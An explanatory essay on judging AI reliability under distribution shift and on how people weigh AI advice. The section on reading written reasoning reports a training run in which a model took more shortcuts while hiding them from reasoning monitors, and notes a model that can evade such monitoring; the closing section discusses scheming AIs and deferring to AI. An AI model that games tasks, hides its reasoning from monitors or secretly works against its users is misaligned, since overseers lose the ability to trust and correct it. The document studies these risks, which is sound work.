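Sometimes the kinds differ in their right answers, so the user can't count them directly. The clinic can't count its ill patients before it has diagnosed them. But it knows that with the old scanner, the model flagged 95% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If it starts flagging 44% of patients, and p is the share who are ill, then

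0.95p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.44,

so p is 40%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) proposes a more refined estimate of this type, and reports that it beat the leading earlier method on two standard sets of small images. Both calculations assume that ill patients look the same to the model as they did before, and likewise healthy ones.

The new scanner breaks that assumption. The model now flags half of the ill patients and 5% of the healthy ones, or 14% of all patients when one in five is ill. With 14% in the equation, p is about 5%. The clinic would conclude that disease had become rare and that the model was still right 90% of the time. In fact, the model is right 86% of the time and misses half of the people who need treatment.

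### Detecting unusual inputs

If the clinic can't measure the model's accuracy on unfamiliar cases, it could at least try to recognize those cases and send them to a doctor. To build one common type of detector, developers run the training cases through the model and record the numbers that one of its internal layers produces for each. They do the same for a new case, measure how far its numbers are from those of the nearest training cases, and flag the case if that distance exceeds a cutoff. They set the cutoff so that only a small share of familiar cases, such as 5%, exceed it.

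Suppose such a detector flags 5% of familiar cases and 80% of unfamiliar ones, and that 10% of the cases in use are unfamiliar. Out of every 1,000 cases, it will flag 125, of which 80 (64%) are unfamiliar. Of the 875 it doesn't flag, 20 (2%) are unfamiliar. If the model is right on 95% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones, the user should expect it to be right on about 73% of flagged cases and 94% of the rest. She can therefore use the flag to estimate how likely a case is to be unfamiliar, which she needs to know to update on the model's answer.

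The 80% figure is the weak point because developers can measure it only on unusual cases they thought to try, and the detector may classify other unusual cases as ordinary. For example, in a 2018 study, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues used photographs of animals and vehicles to train models to estimate how probable an image was. The models rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than the photographs.

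Even a detector that measured unfamiliarity perfectly would probably not have flagged the altered riddles, because they were nearly identical to famous ones. A detector may also flag many cases that the model handles well, such as questions full of spelling mistakes. People outside the company that built a large model usually don't have its training data, so they can only compare new cases with their own test cases.

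### Agreement between models

A model's stated confidence often stays high when its accuracy falls, so it is a poor guide to reliability on unfamiliar cases. More generally, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that existing methods for estimating accuracy without labels (known right answers) rely entirely on evidence from the model being evaluated, whose predictions may themselves be biased by the distribution shift. Its own method also uses a second, more broadly trained model.

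Comparing several models can, under the right conditions, reveal their accuracy without any labels at all. Suppose developers train the same network many times, changing only its random starting point and the order of the examples. Shown a certain picture, 80% of the resulting models answer "cat" and 20% answer "dog". Two of them picked at random will agree with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

Now suppose the group is calibrated, so that 80% of the pictures that divide it this way really are cats. A model picked at random is then right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, which is also 0.68. So in a calibrated group, the rate at which two models agree equals their accuracy. According to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), this holds approximately on familiar data.

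On unfamiliar data, the group may stop being calibrated. If only 60% of the pictures in the example were cats, a model picked at random from the group would be right 56% of the time, but two models would still agree 68% of the time.

In a second method, meant to allow for this, researchers measure how often pairs of models agree on familiar cases and on new ones, then plot one rate against the other. For some shifts the points fall on a straight line, and the models' accuracies, plotted the same way, fall on nearly the same line. If agreement on new cases equals 0.9 times agreement on familiar cases, minus 10 percentage points, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar cases should have about 75.5% accuracy on new ones. The 2024 survey notes that the pattern does not hold for every shift, and the user can't check the accuracy line without labels for the new cases.

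The method also needs models whose answers differ enough. Developers now often make several versions of a model by lightly retraining one large model, and these versions may be too similar. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares ways of varying them. The only one that worked reliably was starting each version with a different random final layer, the part that turns the model's internal numbers into an answer. Combining models trained on different data could also work.

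Agreement seems better at ranking models than at measuring how good they are. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports rank correlations (1 is a perfect ordering) of 0.93 and 0.98 between predicted and actual performance on two shifted image datasets, even though the models were badly calibrated on both. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) tests ways of rating language models from their answers to unlabeled questions. Two existing methods ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but overrated every model, by an average of 14 points for one method and 10 for the other. The ratings were still useful for combining answers. The paper's own method, also label-free, got 72.4% of questions right, compared with 62.3% for a simple majority vote.

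If models make the same mistakes, we would expect their reliability to be overrated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote gave no way to tell which model that was.

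*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. In one set of questions, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. A user therefore can't assume that models from different companies make errors independently, and as models improve, their agreement may become weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

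Asking one model repeatedly has the same problem in a worse form. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 model answers, with 50 attempts at each question. On 77% of a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025) gave the same answer in at least 80% of attempts, but that answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and about as accurate overall, and its consistent answers were wrong 36% of the time.

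Disagreement between models is easier to use than agreement, because if two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, at least one is wrong, whatever the distribution shift. *DiscoUQ* (2026) uses the content of disagreements as well as the vote count. On 252 general-knowledge questions that divided five AI agents, its score for the agents' written arguments ranked a correct majority answer above an incorrect one 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the vote count. When all five agents agree, the vote count is the same for right and wrong answers, so it can't distinguish them.

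### Leaving a subject out

Developers can also create a shift on purpose, using cases whose correct answers they already know. They remove a whole subject from the training data, train the model on the rest, and test it on what they removed. They repeat this for each subject. The results show how much accuracy falls on subjects the model was not trained on. An ordinary test can't show this because its cases come from the same subjects as the training data.

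In 2021 Koh, Sagawa and colleagues made a similar comparison across hospitals. A model trained to spot tumors in tissue slides from three hospitals was right on about 93% of new slides from those three. On slides from two other hospitals, it was right on about 85% and 70%. Someone who had tested the model at only the first of those two would have expected a drop of about 8 points at the second, where the drop was about 23 points.

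So a user needs results from many left-out groups, and even then she has to assume that her own case resembles them. If accuracy falls by 5 to 25 points across ten left-out hospitals, a similar fall is a reasonable guess for an eleventh hospital of the same type, but a poor one for a field clinic with portable equipment.

Developers can seldom leave a subject out of a large language model's training, because training costs too much to repeat and it is hard to remove every text on a subject such as chemistry from internet data. But users can leave a subject out when they fit a correction to the model's confidence. For example, they can fit the correction on law and history questions, then test whether it still works on chemistry. *CALIBER* describes a similar test of models trained on mathematics problems.

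### Sets of possible answers

All these methods rate the model. Conformal prediction instead changes the model's output, replacing a single answer with a set of answers that should contain the right one a chosen percentage of the time.

To get sets of answers that include the right one 90% of the time, developers take 99 cases with known answers. For each case, they compute a score for how improbable the model rated the right answer, such as one minus the probability it assigned to that answer. They use the 90th smallest score as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.85, the model lists every diagnosis for a new patient to which it assigns a probability of at least 15%.

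The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, her score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks when all the scores are put in order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case her true diagnosis is in the set. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a bad model produces large sets.

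The argument requires that the population stay the same. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 94% of easy cases and 54% of hard ones. If 90% of cases are easy, the average is the guaranteed 90%. If only 30% are easy, it falls to 66%. Developers can adjust for this by giving the scores the weights from before, 1/3 for an easy case and 7 for a hard one, and raising the cutoff until the weighted share reaches 90%. The sets become longer, and the guarantee holds again as long as the weights are right and the scores for each kind of case are distributed as they were in the test.

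Moderate shifts may do little harm even without weights. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) uses a related method to decide which of a model's answers to accept, while keeping errors among them below a chosen rate. The guarantee does not hold under distribution shift, but when the experimenters brightened the test photographs, the error rate changed little. The method accepted fewer answers, which is safer than accepting more wrong ones. The test covered only one type of distortion in one image model, so it is little evidence about other shifts.

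When the nature of the shift is unknown, a small labeled sample of new cases can help. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) trains a second model, the audit model, to predict when the original model is right. This can be much easier than learning the original task again. For example, if the clinic's model fails only on faint images, the audit model mainly has to learn how faint an image must be for the clinic's model to fail.

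### Reading the model's written reasoning

When a language model writes out its reasoning, contradictions or obvious mistakes might reveal that its judgment is impaired, as slurred speech does for a human forecaster. A person or a second model can check the reasoning for these signs.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI models check solutions for errors. Three leading models wrote solutions in numbered steps to 79 very hard physics questions. Physicists and AI models then looked for the first false step in each of the 237 solutions, and the lead author settled their disagreements. In the final classification, 107 solutions contained an error. Eight models, called monitors, then checked the solutions. One monitor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had written a third of them.

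When the monitors weren't told the right answers, their average balanced accuracy was 0.64. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The best monitor, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 0.84. It flagged 73% of the flawed solutions and passed 96% of the sound ones. When 45% of solutions are flawed, as in this set, a solution it flags has about a 94% chance of containing an error, and one it passes has a 19% chance.

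Giving the monitors the right answers raised their average to 0.80, mostly because they could compare each solution's answer with the correct one. The share of wrong-answer solutions they caught rose by 30 percentage points, but they did no better on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Published scores for monitors that had the answer key will therefore overstate how well monitors do on unfamiliar cases, where no key exists.

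Yeadon and colleagues also told seven of the monitors that a flawed solution's wrong answer was correct. The monitors then flagged such solutions 39 percentage points less often than when they were given no answer. Fable 5's rate fell from 83% to 19%. A user who asks one model to check another's reasoning should therefore keep her own guess out of the request.

The written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google looked for shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well on a task without doing it as intended. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent.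 The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. The run was not part of any released model. Still, the pressure on the reasoning seems to have caused the fall in mentions of shortcuts, because mentions stayed roughly constant in a similar run after Google hid the reasoning. Taking shortcuts is a different fault from reasoning badly, but similar pressure could remove the signs of bad reasoning without improving the reasoning itself.

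In its report, Google advises other developers to keep reasoning transparent. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review by the blogger thezvi, quotes Google's statement that it avoids training directly against its monitors, and notes that Google ranks reading the reasoning among its most effective techniques. According to the review, Argon can often evade such monitoring when it has a motive, but performs worse on hard tasks when it does. Written reasoning may therefore be most informative on problems the model can't solve without it.

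Before relying on a model's stated reasoning, a user would want to know how closely it matches the model's actual process. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish tests of this but run them differently, and that Google DeepMind doesn't systematically include them in its safety reports. An outside group has tested 18 leading models, so a common standard seems feasible.

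### Why every method needs an assumption

Suppose a clinic has run a diagnostic model on 1,000 images from a new scanner, and nobody yet knows the diagnoses. The model's answers might all be right, or half might be wrong because the disease looks different on this scanner. The old test results, the new images, and the model's answers, confidence and written reasoning could be identical in both cases, as could the answers of every other model the clinic consults. A method that uses only this evidence must give the same estimate in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one.

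Better statistics can't remove this problem. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) calls the task ill-posed when the new cases can differ from the old ones in any way at all. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) says that without assumptions about the shift, the new answers can't be meaningfully predicted. The user therefore has to assume that something has stayed the same, such as the accuracy on each kind of case or how each disease appears.

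She often has some basis for choosing. If the clinic's patients have become older because a retirement home opened nearby, she can reasonably reweight the test results by age. If there is an epidemic, ill patients probably look as they did before, and the clinic can estimate how many there are. If the clinic has bought a new scanner, neither assumption is safe, and it should find out the correct diagnoses for some of the new cases.

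A random sample of 100 new cases with confirmed diagnoses would give the model's accuracy to within about 10 percentage points, and 400 would give it to within about 5. More detailed questions cost more. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers how many labels it takes to check that prediction sets work for each of K possible answers separately, to within an error of ε. The number grows in proportion to

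K × log K / ε²,

so halving the permitted error takes four times as many labels. Rare diseases add to the cost, since the clinic has to wait for enough patients who have them. Even a labeled sample supports a forecast only if next month's cases resemble this month's.

### Learning to defer

A clinic that can estimate the model's reliability on each case can use those estimates to divide the work. *Learning to defer* is a method for training a system to do this, so that it answers some cases itself and defers the rest to a person. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard version before extending it.

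Let x be a case, y its right answer, h(x) the model's answer and m the person's. Let r(x) be 1 if the system sends the case to the person and 0 if it keeps it. Training tries to minimize

L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) × 1(h(x) ≠ y) + r(x) × 1(m ≠ y)],

where E means the average over cases and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The formula counts the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the person's mistakes on the cases it sends. The best possible rule is to send a case to the person whenever

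P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x).

The left side is the chance that the person will get this case right. The right side is the probability of the most likely answer given x, which is also the best model's chance of being right. If the person is right on 90% of cases like this one and the most likely answer has an 85% chance of being right, the person should decide. The formula treats all mistakes alike, so the clinic would have to change it to count a missed disease four times as heavily as a needless treatment.

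The loss L jumps whenever r switches between 0 and 1, which makes it hard to minimize directly. Developers therefore treat "ask the person" as one more possible answer. During training, they raise the model's score for the right answer on every case, and raise its score for "ask the person" on cases the person got right. In use, the system picks the highest-scoring option.

### When the person gets tired

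The standard method assumes that the person is equally reliable all day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. A system trained on their average performance would send them too few cases early and too many later.

Mou and colleagues let the rule depend on time. The system sends case x at time t to the person when

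P_t(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x),

so only the left side varies. They built two versions. One learns a separate score for "ask the person" at each point in a session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one case to the next, and also takes in whether the person was right on earlier cases. In use, it receives this feedback only for cases it sent to the person, since she didn't answer the others.

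In the first experiment, the system sorted small photos into ten categories, in sessions of 50. It could send any photo to a simulated person whose accuracy rose and fell like that of one of three real annotators. The percentages of correct decisions were as follows.

| System | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores time | 90.4 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| Separate score for each point in the session | 93.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
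| Recurrent network with feedback | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Recurrent network without feedback | 93.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 |

The gain was largest for annotator 454, whose accuracy dropped sharply after the 30th image. When Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' actual answers, the recurrent network's gains over the system that ignores time were similar to those in the simulation, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. The 0.8-point gain could be due to chance, since each annotator had given only 200 answers.

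The second experiment used chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist who tired over each working day. Accounting for the time of day raised the system's average score from 0.79 to 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the third experiment, on sorting abusive tweets, the recurrent network gained 0.9 to 1.4 points under three invented patterns of change.

The X-ray result probably overstates the benefit in a hospital, because Mou and colleagues exaggerated the radiologist's tiredness to make the methods easier to compare. In all three simulations, the person's accuracy also depended only on the time, but tired radiologists may do worse mainly on difficult images.

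Most of the benefit came from learning the usual daily pattern. In the photograph experiment, withholding all feedback reduced performance by at most 0.4 points. Feedback mattered more when the person's accuracy dropped in a way the system hadn't seen in training, but it added no more than about 0.6 points. A system that has stopped sending cases to a tired person gets no feedback about her, so it can't detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending her an occasional case to check.

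### Tracking a model whose reliability changes

For the clinic, the advisor whose judgment may have slipped is the model. The method would need several changes to track it, starting with the right side of the rule. Mou and colleagues assume that the task and the model stay fixed, so the model's chance of being right on a given case never changes. Under distribution shift, the system should send a case to the doctor when

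P_t(m = y | x) ≥ P_t(h(x) = y | x).

The right side is now the current chance that the model's actual answer is right. Its own stated confidence can't stand in for this.

The feedback would also have to cover how the model did on recent cases, including those it handled itself. Somebody would have to check a sample of them against confirmed diagnoses, not just the doctor's opinion, because she makes mistakes too. Ideally, the component that assigns cases would also use information from outside the model, such as which scanner took the image. In Mou and colleagues' design, it uses the model's own internal description of each case, which the same shift may distort.

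The daily pattern is the hardest part to replace. A system can learn when to expect tiredness because it returns every afternoon, but a new scanner arrives once, and the system may have no earlier example to learn from. Developers could train the system on many simulated distribution shifts, but it would have to rely mostly on feedback, which contributed little in these experiments.

Feedback also takes time to arrive. Suppose the model's accuracy falls from 95% to 60% overnight, and the clinic checks one in ten of its answers. Among 20 checked answers, the clinic would expect one mistake if accuracy had not changed and eight if it had fallen. If the clinic raises the alarm at five mistakes, it will catch the change about 95% of the time and hardly ever raise a false alarm. But by the time it has checked 20 answers, the model will have given 200, about 80 of them wrong. Checking every answer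 for the first few days after a known change, such as the arrival of a scanner, would cut the number of wrong answers given by that point to about eight.

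## How people weigh AI advice on unfamiliar cases

While the clinic is finding out how well the model works on the new scanner, its doctors have to decide how much to rely on each answer. Experiments suggest that people treat familiar and unfamiliar cases too much alike. Warning people which cases are unusual seems to help.

### Weight of advice

To measure reliance, researchers often ask a person for an estimate, show her some advice and then ask again. Her *weight of advice* is how far she moved, as a share of the distance to the advice:

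weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a doctor expects a patient to stay in the hospital for 10 days. A model predicts 20 days, and she changes her estimate to 14. Her weight of advice is (14 − 10) / (20 − 10), or 0.4. The weight would be zero if she ignored the advice and one if she adopted it. It is undefined when the advice matches her first estimate, although the match may have made her more confident. For yes-or-no questions, researchers can count how often people switch to the advised answer, or how often their answers agree with it.

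You can't tell from the weight alone whether someone relied on the advice too much or too little, because the ideal weight depends on the advisor's errors. Suppose the ideal weight for this model is 0.8 on familiar patients and 0.2 on unfamiliar ones, but the doctor uses 0.5 for everyone. If she again estimates 10 days and the model estimates 20, she will always answer 15, when she should say 18 for a familiar patient and 12 for an unfamiliar one. If she sees equal numbers of each, her weight will match the average ideal weight even though every answer is three days from the one she should give.

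Real measurements are ambiguous in the same way. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) used a related measure with specialists who scored sleep recordings with an AI's help. The specialists took up a median of about 46% of what the AI offered, with individuals ranging from 10% to 78%. This partial uptake could reflect sensible scrutiny, missed improvements or both.

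### Early experiments on distribution shift

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied people's reliance on machine-learning models under covariate shift. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, compared familiar and unfamiliar cases in three tasks, with 1,296 online workers in each.

In two of the tasks, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release or reoffend within two years. In the third, they guessed someone's profession from a short biography. The experimenters had trained the models only on defendants older than about 25 and on longer biographies, so younger defendants and shorter biographies were unfamiliar to the models. Each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases.

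One group worked alone, two groups saw the model's predictions only on practice cases, and three groups also saw them while judging the real cases. The predictions came with highlights on the details that had influenced the model most, but no label marked unfamiliar cases. The table shows how often people and models were right when they worked separately.

| Task | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, unfamiliar | Model, unfamiliar |
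|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

In the tasks about defendants, participants agreed with the model about 10 percentage points less often on unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that people recognized the model was more likely to be wrong. But much of the drop may have come from people and models judging young defendants differently, rather than from people giving the advice less weight. Agreement also fell significantly in the group that worked alone without seeing predictions, and in the reoffending task it didn't fall significantly in two of the three groups who saw predictions while judging.

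On unfamiliar cases in the pretrial task, people who saw the model's predictions made the same mistakes as the model more often than people who worked alone.

Participants agreed with the model about as often on unfamiliar biographies as on familiar ones. This may have been reasonable, since the model was still about eight points more accurate than people on the unfamiliar ones. Even on those, participants who saw its predictions would have done better to follow it more often. A drop in a model's accuracy reduces how much reliance on it is justified, but people may already be relying on it less than that.

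### Warnings about particular cases

In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues measured how far people adjusted an AI's predictions. The ideal adjustment was larger on unusual cases, where the AI was less reliable. Participants who saw both ordinary and unusual cases made adjustments that were too similar across the two. Their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only one kind. The main difficulty was therefore changing how much to adjust from one case to the next.

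In a second experiment, a warning on unusual cases reduced this error by an average of 35%, an endorsement on ordinary cases by 28%, and both together by 49%. The messages helped people adjust their reliance differently for the two kinds of case. If the 49% reduction applied to the errors in the first experiment, people with a mixture of cases would still be about 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people with only one kind.

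The messages depended on knowing which cases had measurements outside the training range. A similar system might even encourage people to trust the model on the altered riddles, which it is likely to get wrong.

A general warning is easier to provide because nobody has to identify the unusual cases. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found in three experiments set in a medical context that warnings made people less likely to acquire an AI's bias. But such a warning could lead people to discount good advice. If the doctor estimating hospital stays responded by lowering the weight she gives the AI's advice from 0.5 to 0.3 for every patient, her error would shrink from three days to one on unfamiliar patients but grow from three days to five on familiar ones.

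### Disclosing accuracy

Another option is to tell people how often the system is right. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants earned money for identifying the real one. After making their own guesses on five transcripts, they saw an AI's guesses and could switch. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five, and the experimenters told only some participants its accuracy.

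Guessing at random would be right a third of the time, so the advisor with 20% accuracy was worse than chance. People who didn't know its accuracy relied on it enough to become less accurate than they had been on their own. Telling people the accuracy figure prevented this. It also reduced reliance on the 40% advisor, but made little difference to reliance on the 60% advisor, which improved people's accuracy either way. Bhattacharya and colleagues' explanation is that participants had expected the AI to be fairly good, so the figure changed their behavior only when it was lower than they expected.

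Disclosing accuracy therefore helped people tell good advisors from bad ones, but it can't show them which of an advisor's answers are wrong. A figure measured on familiar cases will also lead people to rely too much on the advisor in unfamiliar ones. Users need a separate figure for each kind of case and some way to tell which kind they have.

People may respond less to performance they have seen for themselves. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), participants first dealt with a language model that gave either appropriate or irrelevant advice, then received its recommendations on everyday moral dilemmas. Irrelevant early advice did not make these recommendations less persuasive. The contrast with the game-show experiment could arise because moral dilemmas have no answer key, or because participants had no clear accuracy figure.

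People may not trust an AI more after seeing it perform well. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan courses with a human advisor, who in some versions missed an invalid choice. The mistake lowered trust in the advisor, but seeing an AI catch it did not raise trust in the AI. The experiment measured self-reported trust and willingness to use the advisor again, so it is only indirect evidence of how people would weigh the AI's advice.

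Lu and Yin found in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* that when people got little feedback about a model's accuracy, their reliance on it depended on how often it agreed with them on questions they felt sure about. Agreement is a reasonable substitute for feedback if the remaining questions are similar. But a doctor who has seen the model get many obvious diagnoses right on the old scanner has learned little about how it handles faint images from the new one.

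### Explanations

Explanations could help people decide when to rely on advice if bad advice came with bad reasons. In another experiment by Landes and colleagues, a language model gave moral recommendations with good reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, while absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. People seem to have checked that each answer was good enough without giving much credit for a strong argument. That may protect them from nonsense, but it helps little when a model makes mistakes in fluent, coherent prose, as in Akimitsu's economics experiment.

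More elaborate explanations have not reliably helped either. Liu and colleagues let some participants change case details, such as a defendant's age, and see how the model's prediction changed. In the two tasks about defendants, these participants found the help more useful than people who saw fixed highlights did, but they were no more accurate and no less likely to accept the model's mistakes. In the pretrial task, they were also more likely to name age as an important influence on their decisions and less likely to name prior convictions, which were a better guide to the outcome.

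### Confidence and effort

An advisor's stated confidence can affect how hard people think as well as how far they follow the advice. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A person can therefore give a model's answer too little weight and still leave too much of the checking to it.

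Checking less can be rational. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that even someone who responds perfectly to advice may make worse decisions with it, because she no longer finds it worthwhile to gather more information. Suppose a doctor has no idea which of two diagnoses is right. She can order a test that is right 90% of the time, and she considers it worthwhile if it raises her accuracy by at least 15 points. Without advice, she orders the test, which raises her accuracy from 50% to 90%.

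Now suppose she gets advice from a model that is right 80% of the time. The test would add only 10 points, so she skips it to save trouble, and she now misdiagnoses 20% of patients instead of 10%. If a new scanner lowers the model's accuracy to 60%, the test would add 30 points. She will order it again if she knows about the drop, but if she still believes the model is right 80% of the time, she will skip the test and be right only 60% of the time. Since models often remain confident when their accuracy falls, users may skip checks on the cases that need them most.

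AI advice can also discourage people from admitting ignorance. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

If people give good advice too little weight, exaggerating the model's confidence might help. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou reported early evidence that it can, even when the original confidence was well calibrated, in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident in an answer and always moves halfway toward the model's stated confidence. If the model should be 70% confident, showing her 70% will move her only to 60%, but showing her 90% will move her to the correct 70%. On an unfamiliar case where the model is no better than a coin toss, the same 90% will still move her to 70%, when she should stay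 at 50%. Exaggeration that corrects underreliance on familiar cases can therefore cause overreliance on unfamiliar ones.

### Uninformed, informed and misinformed deference

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, distinguish three ways people defer to an AI system. *Uninformed deference* means accepting an answer because doing so is easiest. *Informed deference* is based on reliable signals that the user can interpret and that justify relying on the answer. *Misinformed deference* is based on misleading signals that make unjustified reliance seem justified. They consider misinformed deference especially damaging because it can affect people who pay careful attention.

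In one case, lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. After others questioned whether the decisions existed, one lawyer asked ChatGPT, which replied that they were real. The court penalized the lawyers. They were partly at fault because they could have looked the cases up, but the reply also gave them a false signal of reliability. An outdated accuracy figure or an inflated confidence display can mislead users in the same way, and urging them to pay more attention to such signals would make the problem worse.

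Users also have to understand what an accurate signal means. Karnatak and colleagues describe a system that answers professionals' questions from a collection of reports. When the collection held about 50 reports, the system declined 40% to 70% of questions, and users thought it wasn't very capable. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 reports, the system declined fewer than 10%, and users began to treat a refusal as a sign that the evidence was insufficient.

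### People who supervise AI

People whose job is to find mistakes in a model's work are, like ordinary users, prone to automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and overlook evidence against it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested this with 106 freelancers and 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation of the constructed language Lojban. Participants, who lacked expertise in these subjects, read answers from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and could research them online. Half also received guidance from the same model on what to look up.

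The guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after doing research, even when the answers were wrong, which suggests that the research did not help them recognize mistakes. They may have looked mainly for evidence to support an answer they had already seen.

In a preliminary experiment with an older model, participants instead relied on the model too little. The model alone was right 75% of the time. All 192 participants could question it freely. The half who had no other help were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. The other half also read the model's arguments for both possible answers and were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

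Recchia and colleagues also reexamined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. On general knowledge questions, participants did best when they didn't consult the model, and longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy can improve a team's score without anyone learning to spot the model's mistakes, and it gives no protection on a case that is unfamiliar to both the model and its supervisor.

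## Deferring to AI on questions whose answers cannot be checked

A supervisor who doubts a model's answer about contract law can look up the law, but some questions have no source to check the answer against. Suppose an AI company asks a model whether to delay its next system by six months for more safety work. The company may learn years later how its choice turned out, but it will never see what the other choice would have led to. If the company asks whether a small benefit to many people matters more than a large benefit to a few, no later event will show whether the answer was right.

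Developers also can't train a model on such questions in the usual way. They can reward it for code that runs or a proof that a computer accepts, but for strategic advice they can only reward what reviewers approve of. Suppose 60% of a model's advice is sound, and reviewers approve all of the sound advice and 70% of the rest, or 88% overall. After more training, they approve 97%. Developers can't tell from this rate alone whether the advice is sounder. Perhaps 90% of it is now sound, and reviewers still approve 70% of the rest. Or it may be no sounder than before but more convincing, so that reviewers now approve 37 of every 40 unsound pieces instead of 28.

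### The case for deferring anyway

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, considers how developers could come to rely on AI for questions whose answers cannot be checked. In the essay, deferring means having AIs do nearly all the work of building more capable and trustworthy successors, handling outside threats and making strategic decisions. This is much broader than accepting a forecaster's estimate. People would still make long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern Earth, and could correct the AIs or shut them down.

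Redwood Research expects that developers who don't defer to AIs will find it harder and harder to compete, and that people will eventually be unable to control AIs that turn against them. Its essay focuses on developers who have little time. Redwood claims, without giving an argument, that these developers would probably do best to defer to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires. It also considers this hugely risky and thinks more time for safety work would be much better.

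For deference to go well, the AIs must not be scheming, meaning secretly working against the people who rely on them. They must also be able to reason well where feedback is poor or missing, and apply that ability to work nobody can check. An AI with poor judgment but no hidden aims would be like the drunk forecaster, who tries to help but gives bad advice. Redwood Research thinks that on developers' current path, somewhat more of the risk comes from AIs that are not aligned, wise or competent enough than from scheming. For a careful developer with months to spare, it thinks scheming would account for most of the remaining risk.

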